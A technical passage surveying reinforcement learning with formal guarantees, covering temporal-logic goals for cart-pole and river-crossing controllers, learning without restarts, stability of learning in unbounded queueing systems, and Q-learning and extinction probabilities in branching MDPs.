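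The number of samples is polynomial in the number of states |S|, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it can be enormous. The proof requires every transition probability to be accurate to within ε/(|S|T). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this takes about

k ≈ |S|² · T² · ln(2/δ′) / (2ε²)

trials per action to estimate one probability with confidence 1 − δ′. The factory has five states: the start, and a working and a failed state for each machine. With T = 3,000 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, k is about 170 billion, and the resulting policy is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of optimal. Sharper bounds for rare events would reduce k.

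An engineer who does not know T can use the smallest positive transition probability, p_min, instead:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

For machine B alone, which has two states, this gives about 15 million steps instead of 3,000.

The recurrence time does not carry over to a cart-pole, because with normally distributed noise the cart practically never returns to exactly the same position, speed and angle.

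### When no value of λ is small enough

Kazemi and Soudjani (2020) use the reward of Hahn and colleagues in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, but replace the part of the proof that needs finitely many states. They assume a bound τ, the same for every policy, on the expected number of visits to accepting states in runs that visit them only finitely often. The best expected reward then exceeds the best satisfaction probability by at most λτ. In a finite MDP, such a bound always exists for policies that pick one fixed action in each state.

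An infinite model may have no such bound. Kazemi and Soudjani give the example of a chain that moves from state n to state n + 1 with probability (n − 1)/n and otherwise drops to state 1, where it stays. It starts in state 2, and every state from 3 upwards is accepting. The run is certain to drop eventually, so the goal has probability 0, but the expected number of accepting visits is infinite. Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the expected reward from 0.037 to 0.0059, a factor of about six instead of ten. (The paper's formula gives slightly higher values because it also counts state 2 as accepting.)

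In that chain, the reward still approaches the right answer, but it may not if the controller has choices. Suppose the factory can polish machine B before starting it, and after n steps of polishing the machine breaks down with probability 1/n per part. Polishing forever produces nothing, and every machine that starts eventually breaks down, so every policy meets the goal with probability 0. Yet with λ = 0.001, polishing for a million steps before starting gives an expected reward of 0.999. For any λ, enough polishing brings the expected reward arbitrarily close to 1. This model has infinitely many states because the state includes the number of polishing steps.

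Even when τ exists, its value is unknown without a model, so Kazemi and Soudjani also train on the negation of the goal. For any policy, the expected reward for the negation is at least the probability of violating the goal, so one minus this reward is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the goal. This bound does not involve τ.

This argument requires a deterministic automaton for the negation. Otherwise, a learner minimizing violations can hide them through its nondeterministic choices. The theorem as printed omits this condition, but the cart-pole goal meets it with a three-state automaton.

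### Starting with an easier target

The cart-pole has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The cart must always stay within 1 metre of the centre, and the pole must always stay within 12 degrees of upright. The cart must also reach the stretch between 0.4 and 1 metre at some point.

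In the second task, a boat crosses a river 200 units wide with a strong, uneven current. It starts between positions 60 and 100 on the left bank and must land between 95 and 105 on the right bank. The model has six variables, and the controller chooses among 12 directions.

Kazemi and Soudjani used advantage actor-critic, which, like DDPG, trains one neural network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate values. When they trained it directly on either task, it did not converge within 24 hours, because success was too rare to learn from.

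They then trained it on a sequence of easier goals. For the cart-pole, the first target was the whole range from −1 to 1 metre, so the learner only had to balance the pole. The target then shrank to between 0.01 and 1, and finally to between 0.4 and 1. Any run that meets the strict goal also meets the relaxed ones. The automaton stays the same throughout, so the networks keep their shape and training can continue from the previous stage. After each change of target, the actor stays fixed while the critic learns the values for the new goal, so that the actor is not trained on outdated values. Then both train together.

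With this sequence, training took 44 minutes for the cart-pole and 70 minutes for the boat. The learned lower bounds were 0.9526 for the cart-pole and 0.9810 for a boat starting at position 80. In 50,000 simulated runs of each, the cart-pole failed 515 times (1.03 per cent) and the boat always landed in the target.

Much of the gap between the boat's bound and its perfect record comes from λ. Until the boat lands, it has not met the goal, so every step counts as an accepting transition for the negation and has a probability λ of being scored as a failure. At its desired speed of 1.75 units per step, the boat needs at least 115 steps to cross, so even a perfect policy cannot score above (1 − λ)¹¹⁵:

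| Boat's target | λ | Highest possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 0.005 | 0.56 |
| 80 to 120 | 0.0035 | 0.67 |
| 85 to 115 | 0.002 | 0.79 |
| 90 to 110 | 0.0005 | 0.94 |
| 95 to 105 | 0.0001 | 0.989 |

Kazemi and Soudjani report that the bound rose at every stage, although the target narrowed. Judging by the table, the smaller λ seems to account for much of this rise.

The boat's simulated runs are good evidence because a run that reaches the target has met the goal, whatever happens afterwards. None of the 50,000 runs failed, so the failure rate from that starting position is below about 0.006 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

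The cart-pole simulations cannot support the same conclusion, because the cart-pole's goal includes staying safe forever. Kazemi and Soudjani conclude from them that the probability of meeting the goal is at least 0.975. The true probability is 0, because normally distributed noise changes the pole's angular velocity at every step, and eventually a disturbance will be large enough to push the pole past 12 degrees whatever the controller does.

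The learned bound of 0.9526 has the same weakness, because it comes from training episodes of 500 steps. These figures measure how well the policy balances the pole over a few hundred steps, which may be all an engineer needs. If the 515 failures were spread evenly over runs of 500 steps, about 13 per cent of runs would last 100,000 steps.

The networks also may not have found the best policy. The convergence theorem is about the best possible reward as λ shrinks, and actor-critic training with neural networks may not reach that reward.

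### Learning without restarts

All these methods restart the system many times during training, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a factory that runs continuously. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in a journal in 2026, presents a way for the agent to learn from a single run without restarts.

The method's two main assumptions are that the MDP is finite and communicating, so the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and that the goal is an absolute liveness specification. Such a goal is still met when any finite beginning is added to a successful run. "Eventually keep the pole upright for good" qualifies, but "always keep the pole upright" does not, because one early fall violates it. Under these assumptions, the agent can recover from any mistake, and the highest probability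 of satisfying the goal is either 0 or 1.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and maximises its average reward per step. This reward was misleading in the earlier example, where half of the runs got stuck without any events. In a communicating MDP, the agent can always leave a region without events and go to a better one.

The automaton can still get stuck even if the system does not. For example, if the goal is to end up permanently in one of two rooms, the automaton guesses which one, and after a wrong guess it can never accept. The method adds an action that returns the automaton to its initial state for a penalty, while the physical system stays where it is. The penalty must be high enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. The proof shows that 1/f is enough, where f is a lower bound on how often resets occur under policies that never stop using them.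 Like λ, this penalty depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps a running estimate r̄ of the average reward alongside its Q-table. After each step it computes the error

d = reward − r̄ + max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

It then adds αd to the table entry and ηαd to r̄, where α is the learning rate and η is a positive constant. Subtracting r̄ keeps the values from growing without limit, so no discount is needed.

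The experiments cover ten finite models with between 4 and 2,592 states. In the runs without restarts, the researchers tried 200 random settings for each method on each model, with 10 million training steps per setting. For every model, the average-reward method found a policy that meets the goal with probability 1 under at least some settings. On many models, neither the method of Hahn and colleagues nor a related one by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) had a successful setting.

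When the older methods could restart and the researchers tuned every method by hand, the results were mixed. On a small frozen-lake grid, the new method took 1 second, while the older two took 20 and 10. On a grid with 1,296 states, the new method took 16 seconds and the older two took about 3 each. Most models worked with a reset cost of 1, but one needed 150.

The same paper adds a second objective, such as saving fuel, which the agent pursues only among policies that meet the first goal. At random moments, the agent has to show that it can still reach an accepting transition, and it collects the second reward the rest of the time. In all seven test cases, the learned policy met the first goal with probability 1 and earned close to the best possible second reward.

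The theorem and the experiments use finite tables, so they do not cover the cart-pole. The paper leaves neural networks to future work. It also describes a 2024 result by Le and colleagues, who translate every omega-regular goal, not just the absolutely live ones, into average rewards. Their learner solves a series of discounted problems and still relies on restarts.

In a continuous-time MDP, the system stays in each state for a random length of time, so "satisfying the goal" can mean two things. Falah, Guha and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDPs*, provide rewards for both. The learner can maximise the probability that a run meets the goal (the satisfaction reading) or the long-run average share of time that the automaton spends in good states (the expectation reading). The two can favour different policies. For example, one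 policy might always spend one second in every hundred in a good state, while another spends all its time there on half of its runs and none on the rest. The first is better under the satisfaction reading (a probability of 1 against 0.5), but the second is better under the expectation reading (an average share of 0.5 against 0.01).

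## Queues that can grow without bound

In a finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, it can recover from every mistake. An unbounded queue could also empty from any length, but a bad policy can let jobs arrive faster than they leave, and the learner may then never return to the short queues it was learning about.

The state of a scheduling system is the number of jobs in each queue. These counts are whole numbers and need no rounding, so the grid error from the heater example disappears, but there are infinitely many possible states. Two conditions of the Q-learning theorem can then fail. The learner cannot try every action in every state infinitely often if the queues keep growing, and the penalty at each step, usually the number of waiting jobs, has no upper limit.

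### Drift and stability

In a simple example, one server handles one queue. At each step a new job arrives with probability 0.4, and if a job was already waiting, the server finishes one with probability 0.5. While the queue is non-empty, its length changes by an average of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 per step, so a backlog of 20 takes an average of 200 steps to clear. In the long run, the queue is empty a fifth of the time and its average length is 2.4.

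With the two probabilities reversed, the length rises by 0.1 per step on average, and after 10,000 steps about 1,000 jobs are waiting. The queue may never empty, like the growing backlog in the truncation example. A learner observes each length about ten times on average and then never again.

A policy is stable if, from every state, the system returns to some fixed finite set of states in finite expected time. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function L, which assigns each state a non-negative number. Only finitely many states have values below any given bound, and outside some finite set L falls by at least a fixed amount α per step on average. For the first queue, the length is a Lyapunov function with α = 0.1. Like a supermartingale certificate, a Lyapunov function reduces a claim about infinite runs to a check on single steps, but it involves no unsafe set.

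### Exploration can overload a stable system

*On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learning can let queues grow forever even when each available action, used on its own, would keep them stable. In one example, a server chooses which of two queues to work on, and it works much faster when the other queue is empty. The paper's conditions are met if, for example, each queue receives 1 job per minute and the server completes 1.1 per minute while both queues contain jobs and 12 when only one does.

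If the server always gives queue 1 priority, that queue is empty about 9 per cent of the time. The server then clears queue 2 at 12 jobs per minute, which is just enough because it averages 1.09 jobs per minute over time. Always giving queue 2 priority works equally well. But a learner that picks between the queues at random serves each at only 0.55 jobs per minute. Both queues grow, so neither runs empty and the server never reaches its higher speed.

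The theorem covers every algorithm that chooses actions using values stored for the current state and updates only the entry it has just used. Q-learning belongs to this class if its learning rate is constant, its table starts with the same values in every state and its cost is the change in the total queue length. The system is unstable if the probability of choosing one of the actions on a first visit lies in a certain range. A growing queue keeps reaching new lengths, where the table still holds its initial values. These first visits remain a fixed share of all steps, which can be enough to keep the queues growing.

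Ayesta and colleagues also simulated a dispatcher that can send either 80 or 45 per cent of jobs to server 1. The system is stable at 80 per cent and unstable at 45. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps, the average backlog levelled off under the stable rule but kept growing under Q-learning. This happened with both constant and shrinking learning rates, and with two different cost functions.

The simulation was a hard case because the discount factor was only 0.1. While both queues contain jobs, the two actions change the total number of jobs by the same amount on average, and such a low discount factor gives little weight to the later benefit of the stable action. The published rates imply that both queues grow once the unstable action is taken in more than about 10 per cent of steps, and a learner with an untrained table takes it half the time. The theorem does not depend on the discount factor.

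### Planning again at every step

Training a policy on finitely many samples and then freezing it does not solve the problem. Shah, Xie and Xu (2020) point out in *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space* that the system will eventually reach a state outside the training data, where the policy has no data to guide its choice and may serve an empty queue.

For example, suppose that in each step a job arrives at queue 1 with probability 0.3 and at queue 2 with probability 0.1, and one server finishes a job with probability 0.5. The server has enough capacity, since the arrivals need only 80 per cent of its time. But if it tosses a coin to choose which queue to serve in unfamiliar states, queue 1 loses at most 0.25 jobs per step on average in those states, so it grows by at least 0.05 jobs per step.

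Shah and colleagues therefore compute a new decision at every step, using a simulator that can start from any state:

1. From the current state, simulate each action C times and record the next states and rewards.
2. Do the same from each of those next states, and continue to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom of this tree a value of 0. Working upwards, average the results for each action and take the best action at each state.
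4. Choose an action at random, with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a small number.

The method needs no Lyapunov function as input, but the proof assumes that one exists for the optimal policy. It also assumes discounted rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, and a gap between the best and next-best actions that stays above a fixed positive amount. Under these assumptions, the policy is stable if τ is small enough and the tree is large enough. The right settings depend on α. An adaptive version searches for them with statistical tests, and the paper proves that either it finds them or the queue grows no faster than the square of log t, where t is the number of steps.

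The paper calls the algorithm a proof of concept, and by its formula the algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy setting of δ = 0.1, the tree has a depth of 22 and about 10 million samples per action at each state, so one decision takes roughly 10¹⁶⁰ simulated steps. If the optimal values change gradually with the state, a second version needs about 1/α^(2d+4) samples per decision, apart from logarithmic factors, where α is the drift and d is the number of queues. For two queues, halving the drift multiplies this by 256.

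The conditions on the reward are more restrictive than they look. With a reward such as 1/(1 + q), where q is the total number of jobs, the difference between good and bad actions vanishes as q grows, which violates the gap condition. A reward of 1 per completed job avoids this if both queues have the same service probability. Adler and Subramanian (2023), in *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, object that with bounded, discounted rewards the optimal policy may be unstable, for instance when the reward rises towards a maximum as the queue lengthens.

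The paper's example of a Lyapunov function also needs a correction. For a server that always works on the longer queue, the paper gives the square root of q₁² + q₂², which works when the service probabilities are equal. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, with arrival probabilities of 0.45 and 0.04, the function rises on average when both queues are long and queue 2 is slightly longer. Dividing each squared length by that queue's service probability fixes this.

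### Learning unknown rates

Adler and Subramanian keep the unbounded cost and aim for the lowest average cost instead of mere stability. They assume that the system belongs to a known family of models, such as two servers with unknown service rates, and that the learner starts with a probability distribution over that family. Their algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling, which acts as if a randomly drawn guess were true:

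1. Start with empty queues and draw one model from the current distribution.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that model, and update the distribution by Bayes' rule after every step.
3. Stop updating when this phase has lasted longer than the previous one, or when the count for some state and action has more than doubled.
4. Keep the same policy until the queues are empty, then draw a new model.

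The last step prevents a new policy from starting with a large backlog. It only works if the queues empty, so the proof requires the policy for any model in the family to stabilise every other model in it, with limits on the time to return to empty that hold across the whole family. The learner also needs a way to find the optimal policy for each model it draws, though near-optimal policies are enough if they meet the same stability conditions.

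The bound is on regret, the expected total cost over T steps minus T times the lowest possible average cost. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order d · h^d · √(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions and h is the largest possible increase in one step, though the full expression contains a higher power of h. The bound on the average excess cost per step therefore roughly halves whenever T quadruples.

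Adler and Subramanian prove that the longest queue seen by time T grows only like log T. In the single-server example, the maximum is typically about 26 in a million steps and about 43 in a billion, so the learner has few states to learn about. A cruder argument would treat all the states reachable in T steps as a finite model and apply an existing bound. For two queues, this gives a regret bound of order T^2.5, which is useless because it grows faster than T.

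The experiments covered two systems, with 2,000 simulated runs for each setting. In the first, two servers of different speeds share a queue, and the best policy uses the slow server only when the number of jobs exceeds a threshold. In the second, a dispatcher sends each job to one of two separate queues according to their weighted lengths. With arrival rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, regret grew more slowly than time in both systems and was higher at higher arrival rates. Each server's service rate was at least 0.5, so the load never exceeded 70 per cent, and the experiments did not test the algorithm near overload.

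### Improving a policy that already works

Grosof, Maguluri and Srikant (2024), in *Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient for a Family of Infinite-State Queueing MDPs*, start from a stable policy called MaxWeight and improve it. For each service option, MaxWeight multiplies each queue's length by the rate at which that option would clear it and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the largest total. If the options are to serve a queue of 6 jobs at rate 0.9 or a queue of 10 jobs at rate 0.5, the totals are 5.4 and 5, so MaxWeight serves the first queue. MaxWeight needs the service rates but not the arrival rates, and it keeps the system stable whenever the arrival rates are within the system's capacity.

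Each iteration of natural policy gradient then has two steps:

1. Compute the relative value Q(s, a) of every action in every state under the current policy.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by β^Q, where β is greater than 1, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If two actions are equally likely, β is 1.1 and their values differ by 5, the better one's probability rises to 62 per cent. In states with long queues, β is closer to 1, because values there can be very large. MaxWeight normally picks only one action, and multiplication cannot raise the others' probabilities from zero, so an implementation would have to give every action some weight at the start.

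After T iterations, the average queue length is within c/√T of the best possible, where the constant c depends on the system. Every policy along the way is also stable, although the set of allowed policies includes unstable ones. In the single-server example, the reason is easy to see. Let V(n) be the extra waiting caused by starting with n jobs instead of none, added up over all later steps. For arrival probability 0.4 and service probability 0.5,

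V(n) = 5n² + n

On average, V changes by 2.4 − n per step, so it falls whenever at least three jobs are waiting. The relative cost of a stable policy is therefore a Lyapunov function. The next policy chooses actions that are at least as good as measured by V, so V falls at least as fast under that policy, and it is stable too.

This theorem is about optimisation, because it assumes exact values for infinitely many states and therefore a fully known system. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (2024), by Murthy and colleagues, allows estimated values but restricts the search to policies that share one Lyapunov function.

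| Method | What it needs beforehand | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Simulator; bounded rewards; a stable optimal policy must exist | Stability |
| Adler and Subramanian | Family of models; policies that stabilise all of them | Regret of order √T |
| Grosof and colleagues | Exact values; a good stable starting policy | Average queue within c/√T of the optimum |

### Deep learning and later results

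Deep reinforcement learning can control queues well if it starts from a stable policy. Dai and Gluzman (2022) started from such a policy and trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization, a practical relative of natural policy gradient. Grosof and colleagues report that the trained policies came close to optimal in several queueing systems. The method also requires known transition probabilities.

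In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that deep learning algorithms trained online to keep queues short often produce unstable policies. To address this, they modify the cost with a Lyapunov function and transform the state. A logarithm, for instance, maps queue lengths of 10 and 10,000 to 2.3 and 9.2, so a network is less likely to receive inputs far outside the range it was trained on.

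Later theory relaxes some of the assumptions. Murthy and colleagues assume that a policy's values can be estimated accurately. Haque and Maguluri (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise*, prove that when both states and rewards are unbounded, the number of observations one standard estimation method needs grows like 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes four times as much data. *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks* (2025) applies a form of Q-learning to unbounded queues under attack and uses a Lyapunov function to control the queue while the Q-values are still inaccurate.

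Other recent methods avoid the difficulty. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) allows infinitely many states but limits rewards to between 0 and 1, which rules out a cost equal to the queue length. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) gives a queue regret bound that does not depend on the number of actions, but it caps the queue length at L, and the bound has an extra factor of L³ compared with an earlier one. *Diffusion-Based Policies for Dynamic Control of Stochastic Processing Networks* (2026) replaces the queues with a continuous random process and uses deep learning to solve the resulting control problem.

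None of these results gives Q-learning a general guarantee on an unknown queueing system when it has no stable policy to start from. Ayesta and colleagues describe the convergence of model-free algorithms in infinite state spaces as an open problem.

### A short average queue can still exceed any limit

Suppose a hospital can safely hold 19 waiting patients, and its queue behaves like the first single-server example. The queue is certain to reach 20 patients eventually, even though its average length is only 2.4. A stable queue keeps returning to short lengths and starting again, so it eventually reaches every length, just as the capped backlog was certain to empty.

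| Length | Long-run share of time at or above it | Average number of steps until first reached | Probability of reaching it within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 1,317 | almost 1 |
| 20 | 0.036% | about 83,000 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.0006% | about 4.8 million | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.00001% | about 276 million | 0.0004 |

Shah and colleagues prove stability in the sense that, for any small probability θ, a bounded set contains the state with probability at least 1 − θ at each late time. In this example, with θ = 0.001, the set contains all lengths below 18. Adler and Subramanian and Grosof and colleagues bound averages, which limit extremes even less. An average of 2.4 alone implies only that the queue is at 20 or more at most 12 per cent of the time.

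A limit that holds for a whole run has to grow with time. *Near-continuous time Reinforcement Learning for continuous state-action spaces* (2023) proves that if a system satisfies a Lyapunov condition, then with probability at least 1 − δ its state stays within a limit of order √log(n/δ) at all times, where n is the number of events so far. For a fixed limit, an engineer can instead bound the probability of exceeding it over a fixed period, such as the 100,000 steps in the table.

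Scheduling alone cannot guarantee that the queue never reaches 20, because the server cannot stop new arrivals. The system must also turn some jobs away. In the example, capping the queue at 19 loses about nine jobs in 100,000, compared with about six for a cap of 20.

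## Populations that split and die out

Unlike a queue, which grows when jobs arrive from outside, a population grows when its own members produce new ones. For example, a cell divides, a patient infects other people, or a computing task starts further tasks. A branching MDP models a controller acting on such a population. It has finitely many types of entity and finitely many actions for each type. At every step, the controller picks an action for each entity, and each action has a positive cost. Each entity then produces a random collection of zero or more new entities, which replace it. An entity that survives unchanged counts as its own single offspring. The process ends when no entities are left.

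The state is the whole population, such as three subtasks and two interrupts, so there are infinitely many states.

### One value for each type

The model assumes that entities do not affect one another. What an entity produces depends only on its type and on the action chosen for it, as if it were alone. The expected cost of a population is therefore the sum of the expected costs of its members, each counted together with all its descendants. Write V(t) for the lowest expected total cost that starts from one entity of type t. Then

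V(t) = min over actions a of [ c(t, a) + expected sum of V over the offspring ]

An entity without offspring adds only its own cost c(t, a). A model with three types has three cost equations, one per type, and their solution gives the cost of every possible population. The best policy needs only one action per type.

There is no discount factor. Positive costs partly replace it by ruling out a second finite, non-negative solution. If an action had zero cost and replaced an entity with an exact copy, the entity's equation would be V = V, which is true for every V.

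Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2012) report in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* that linear programming finds the values exactly in polynomial time if the probabilities are known and the total rewards are always positive. A model-free learner has to find the same values from observed offspring.

### Splitting a computing job

Hahn and colleagues introduce their 2021 method with the example of a large computing job that a controller can split into subtasks. A subtask can run on a reliable server, which takes 1.6 hours, or on an unreliable one, which takes 1 hour but crashes with probability 0.4, in which case the subtask has to run again. The expected time x on the unreliable server satisfies x = 1 + 0.4x, which gives 1.667 hours, slightly longer than on the reliable server.

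Now suppose that the reliable server also receives urgent work. With probability 0.3, a subtask there triggers an interrupt, which takes 0.1 hours. Each interrupt in turn spawns two more with probability 0.3. The expected time for one interrupt and everything that follows from it is

x = 0.1 + 0.3 · 2x = 0.6x + 0.1

so x = 0.25 hours. A subtask on the reliable server now takes 1.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.675 hours, which is longer than 1.667, and the unreliable server becomes the better choice. A population of three subtasks and two interrupts costs 3 × 1.667 + 2 × 0.25 = 5.5 hours.

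The reversal depends on small numbers. If an interrupt spawned two more with a probability below 0.275, the reliable server would still be better. Larger probabilities change the picture much more:

| Probability that an interrupt spawns two more | Expected time for one interrupt (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 5 |
| 0.5 or more | infinite |

At 0.5, each interrupt produces one new interrupt on average, so every generation adds another 0.1 expected hours and the expected total is infinite. Solving the equation can hide this. At 0.6, for example, the expected total is also infinite, but the equation becomes x = 1.2x + 0.1, whose only finite solution is −0.5 hours.

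### Learning from the offspring

Q-learning for a branching MDP keeps one entry for each type and action. After the learner applies action a to an entity of type t, pays the cost c and sees the offspring, it updates

new Q(t, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(t, a) + α · [ c + Σ min Q(u, b) ]

The sum runs over the offspring u, and the minimum runs over the actions b available to each. In an ordinary MDP, each step produces exactly one successor, so the sum has a single term.

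The correct value of the entry for the interrupt is 0.25. If the entry starts there, with α = 0.1, and the interrupt spawns two more, the estimate in brackets is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.6 and the entry rises to 0.285. If the interrupt spawns none, the estimate is 0.1 and the entry falls to 0.235. The rise happens 30 per cent of the time and the fall 70 per cent, so the entry stays at 0.25 on average.

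The usual convergence proof relies on a contraction, which no longer holds when entities multiply. If a job splits into three subtasks and the estimated value of each is 0.1 hours too high, the estimate for the job is 0.3 hours too high, with no discounting to reduce the error.

Hahn and colleagues therefore squeeze the learned values from above and below towards the optimal ones. The job example shows why this is possible. Suppose the initial guesses are twice the correct values, 0.5 for an interrupt and 3.33 for a subtask, and the optimality equation is applied once to both. The interrupt's value becomes 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is 1.6 times the correct one. The subtask's becomes 1.75 hours on the reliable server, or 1.05 times the correct one. Both values are now at most 1.6 times the correct ones, down from twice. Starting from half the correct values, the same step gives 0.7 times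 the correct value for the interrupt and 0.8 times for the subtask.

In general, doubling all the guesses doubles the offspring's share of the cost but not the immediate cost, so the result is less than double. Likewise, halving them gives more than half. Any table between the two bounds stays between them, and repeated steps bring the bounds together at the optimal values. This argument again requires positive costs. Shrinking learning rates average out the randomness of the sampled offspring, and Hahn and colleagues conclude that the table converges with probability 1.

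The other conditions are those of Watkins and Dayan, with finitely many types instead of finitely many states. The learner must try every action on every type infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed. The learner also needs a way to restart, because a population can die out before some type has appeared.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the learned value grows without limit when the true optimal cost is infinite. The theorem gives no rate, and the growth can be too slow to notice. Suppose that an interrupt spawns two more with probability 0.5, the entry starts at 0 and the learning rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each update raises the entry by an average of 0.1 times the learning rate. After a million updates, the entry averages about 1.4 hours, although the true value is infinite. If the probability is 0.49 instead, the true value is 5 hours and the entry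 averages about 1.25 hours after a million updates. One could hardly tell from the table alone which of the two systems can be controlled at a finite cost.

### Results on eleven models

Hahn and colleagues tested their implementation on 11 models, with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and, by default, episodes of 30 steps. The learned cost was clearly off for two models. It was 5.067 for "protein", where the optimal cost is 6 (a 16 per cent error), and 1.740 for "frozenSmall", where the optimal cost is 1.846 (a 6 per cent error). The benchmarks also include versions of the computing job, but these differ from the version worked out above and have an optimal cost of 5.

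The misses do not contradict the theorem, because a constant learning rate violates one of its conditions. With a rate of 0.1, the entry for the unreliable server falls by 0.067 hours after a success and rises by 0.1 after a crash, even when it starts at the correct value. The two servers differ by only 0.008 hours, so the learner's preference would keep switching. (The mistake is cheap, at half a per cent of the running time.)

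Fluctuating entries also tend to make the learned cost too low. Suppose two actions both cost 6, and each entry is independently equally likely to be 5 or 7. The smaller entry is then 5 three times out of four and averages 5.5. Both misses are too low, which fits this explanation, but ending episodes after 30 steps could also have left some entries undertrained. A rerun with shrinking learning rates and longer episodes would help separate the two causes. Anyone can try this, because Hahn and colleagues published a virtual machine with their software.

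### The probability of dying out

If costs are positive, any policy with a finite expected cost also makes the population die out with probability 1. Sometimes the controller instead aims to maximise the probability that the population eventually dies out, as with an infection, or to minimise it, as with an endangered species.

Independence still reduces the problem to one number per type, but the numbers now combine differently. Two offspring cost 2x on average, whereas both of their family lines die out with probability q². The equations therefore contain products. Consider an entity that dies with probability 0.5 and otherwise turns into three of its kind:

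q = 0.5 + 0.5q³

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, which are 1 and about 0.618. The extinction probability is the smaller one, as with the growing backlog in the truncation example. Its exact value is (√5 − 1)/2, which is irrational, so no program can print it exactly as a decimal or a fraction.

Etessami and colleagues approximate such values with a form of Newton's method, which replaces the curve by its tangent at each step and solves the resulting linear equation. In this example, four steps from 0 give 0.5, 0.6, 0.6174 and 0.61803, while applying the equation itself four times gives 0.602. When the controller has a choice of actions, each step requires solving a linear program. Before these steps, the algorithm identifies the types whose best extinction probability is exactly 0 or 1, which also takes polynomial time.

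The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of digits required. It also produces a policy whose value is within any chosen error of the optimum. Etessami and colleagues had already proved that an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, and that it gains nothing by treating entities of the same type differently. The same equations describe procedures that call one another and have a single way to return.

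Comparing the best extinction probability exactly with a threshold is much harder. Etessami and colleagues put the question "is it at least p?" in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. They also point out that the question is at least as hard as two notorious problems, even when the controller has no choices at all:

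- The square-root sum problem asks whether a sum such as √2 + √3 is below a given number. Computing more digits settles each case where the two differ, but nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits is always enough.
- PosSLP asks whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive integer. The integer can be far too long to write down. Squaring the number 2 a hundred times in a row gives a result with about 10³⁰ binary digits.

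Finding an exactly optimal policy is hard for the same reason, although finding a nearly optimal one is easy. Two actions may lead to extinction probabilities that differ only in a digit far past the decimal point. Choosing the wrong action then barely changes the probability of extinction, but proving which is better may require computing both probabilities to that digit.

Progress on PosSLP was slow until recently. Bürgisser and Jindal (2023), in *On the Hardness of PosSLP*, gave the first evidence that the problem is hard. They showed that if an unproven conjecture about polynomials holds, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for PosSLP would give such algorithms for every problem in NP. *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024) lists the counting hierarchy as the best known upper bound. This hierarchy lies inside PSPACE and consists of problems that become easy with a fixed number of layers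 of questions of the form "do more than half of these exponentially many cases succeed?"

In *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, Meiburg (2026) claims that PosSLP is in a lower level of the counting hierarchy. The manuscript also places the existential theory of the reals in that hierarchy. This is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Etessami and colleagues' PSPACE bound relies on this problem, so if the proof is correct, the extinction threshold is also in the counting hierarchy. Meiburg says that ChatGPT wrote essentially the whole manuscript and that researchers are still working through it. He also says that OpenAI released a similar proof with a weaker bound in October 2026. In November, Pak's paper on shortest paths, *Convexity is overrated* (2026), still described the PosSLP bound as "claimed". Neither proof would provide a fast algorithm.

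For an engineer, the hardness rarely matters. If an infection has to die out with probability at least 0.99 and the algorithm returns 0.9931 with an error below 0.0001, the requirement is met. The difficulty arises only when the true value is extremely close to the threshold, and measured probabilities are seldom accurate enough for such a small difference to be meaningful.

### Keeping a dangerous type from appearing

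A population may be harmless until a particular type appears. Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (*Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations*, 2015) suggest the example of a tumour treated with several drugs, where the aim is to minimise the probability that a malignant or resistant cell ever arises.

Suppose that under drug A a cell dies with probability 0.5, divides with probability 0.4 and becomes resistant with probability 0.1. Drug B halves the chance of resistance to 0.05, but cells die with probability 0.45 and divide with probability 0.5. Let g be the probability that no descendant of a single cell ever becomes resistant. Then

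- for drug A, g = 0.5 + 0.4g², so g = 0.691;
- for drug B, g = 0.45 + 0.5g², so g = 0.684.

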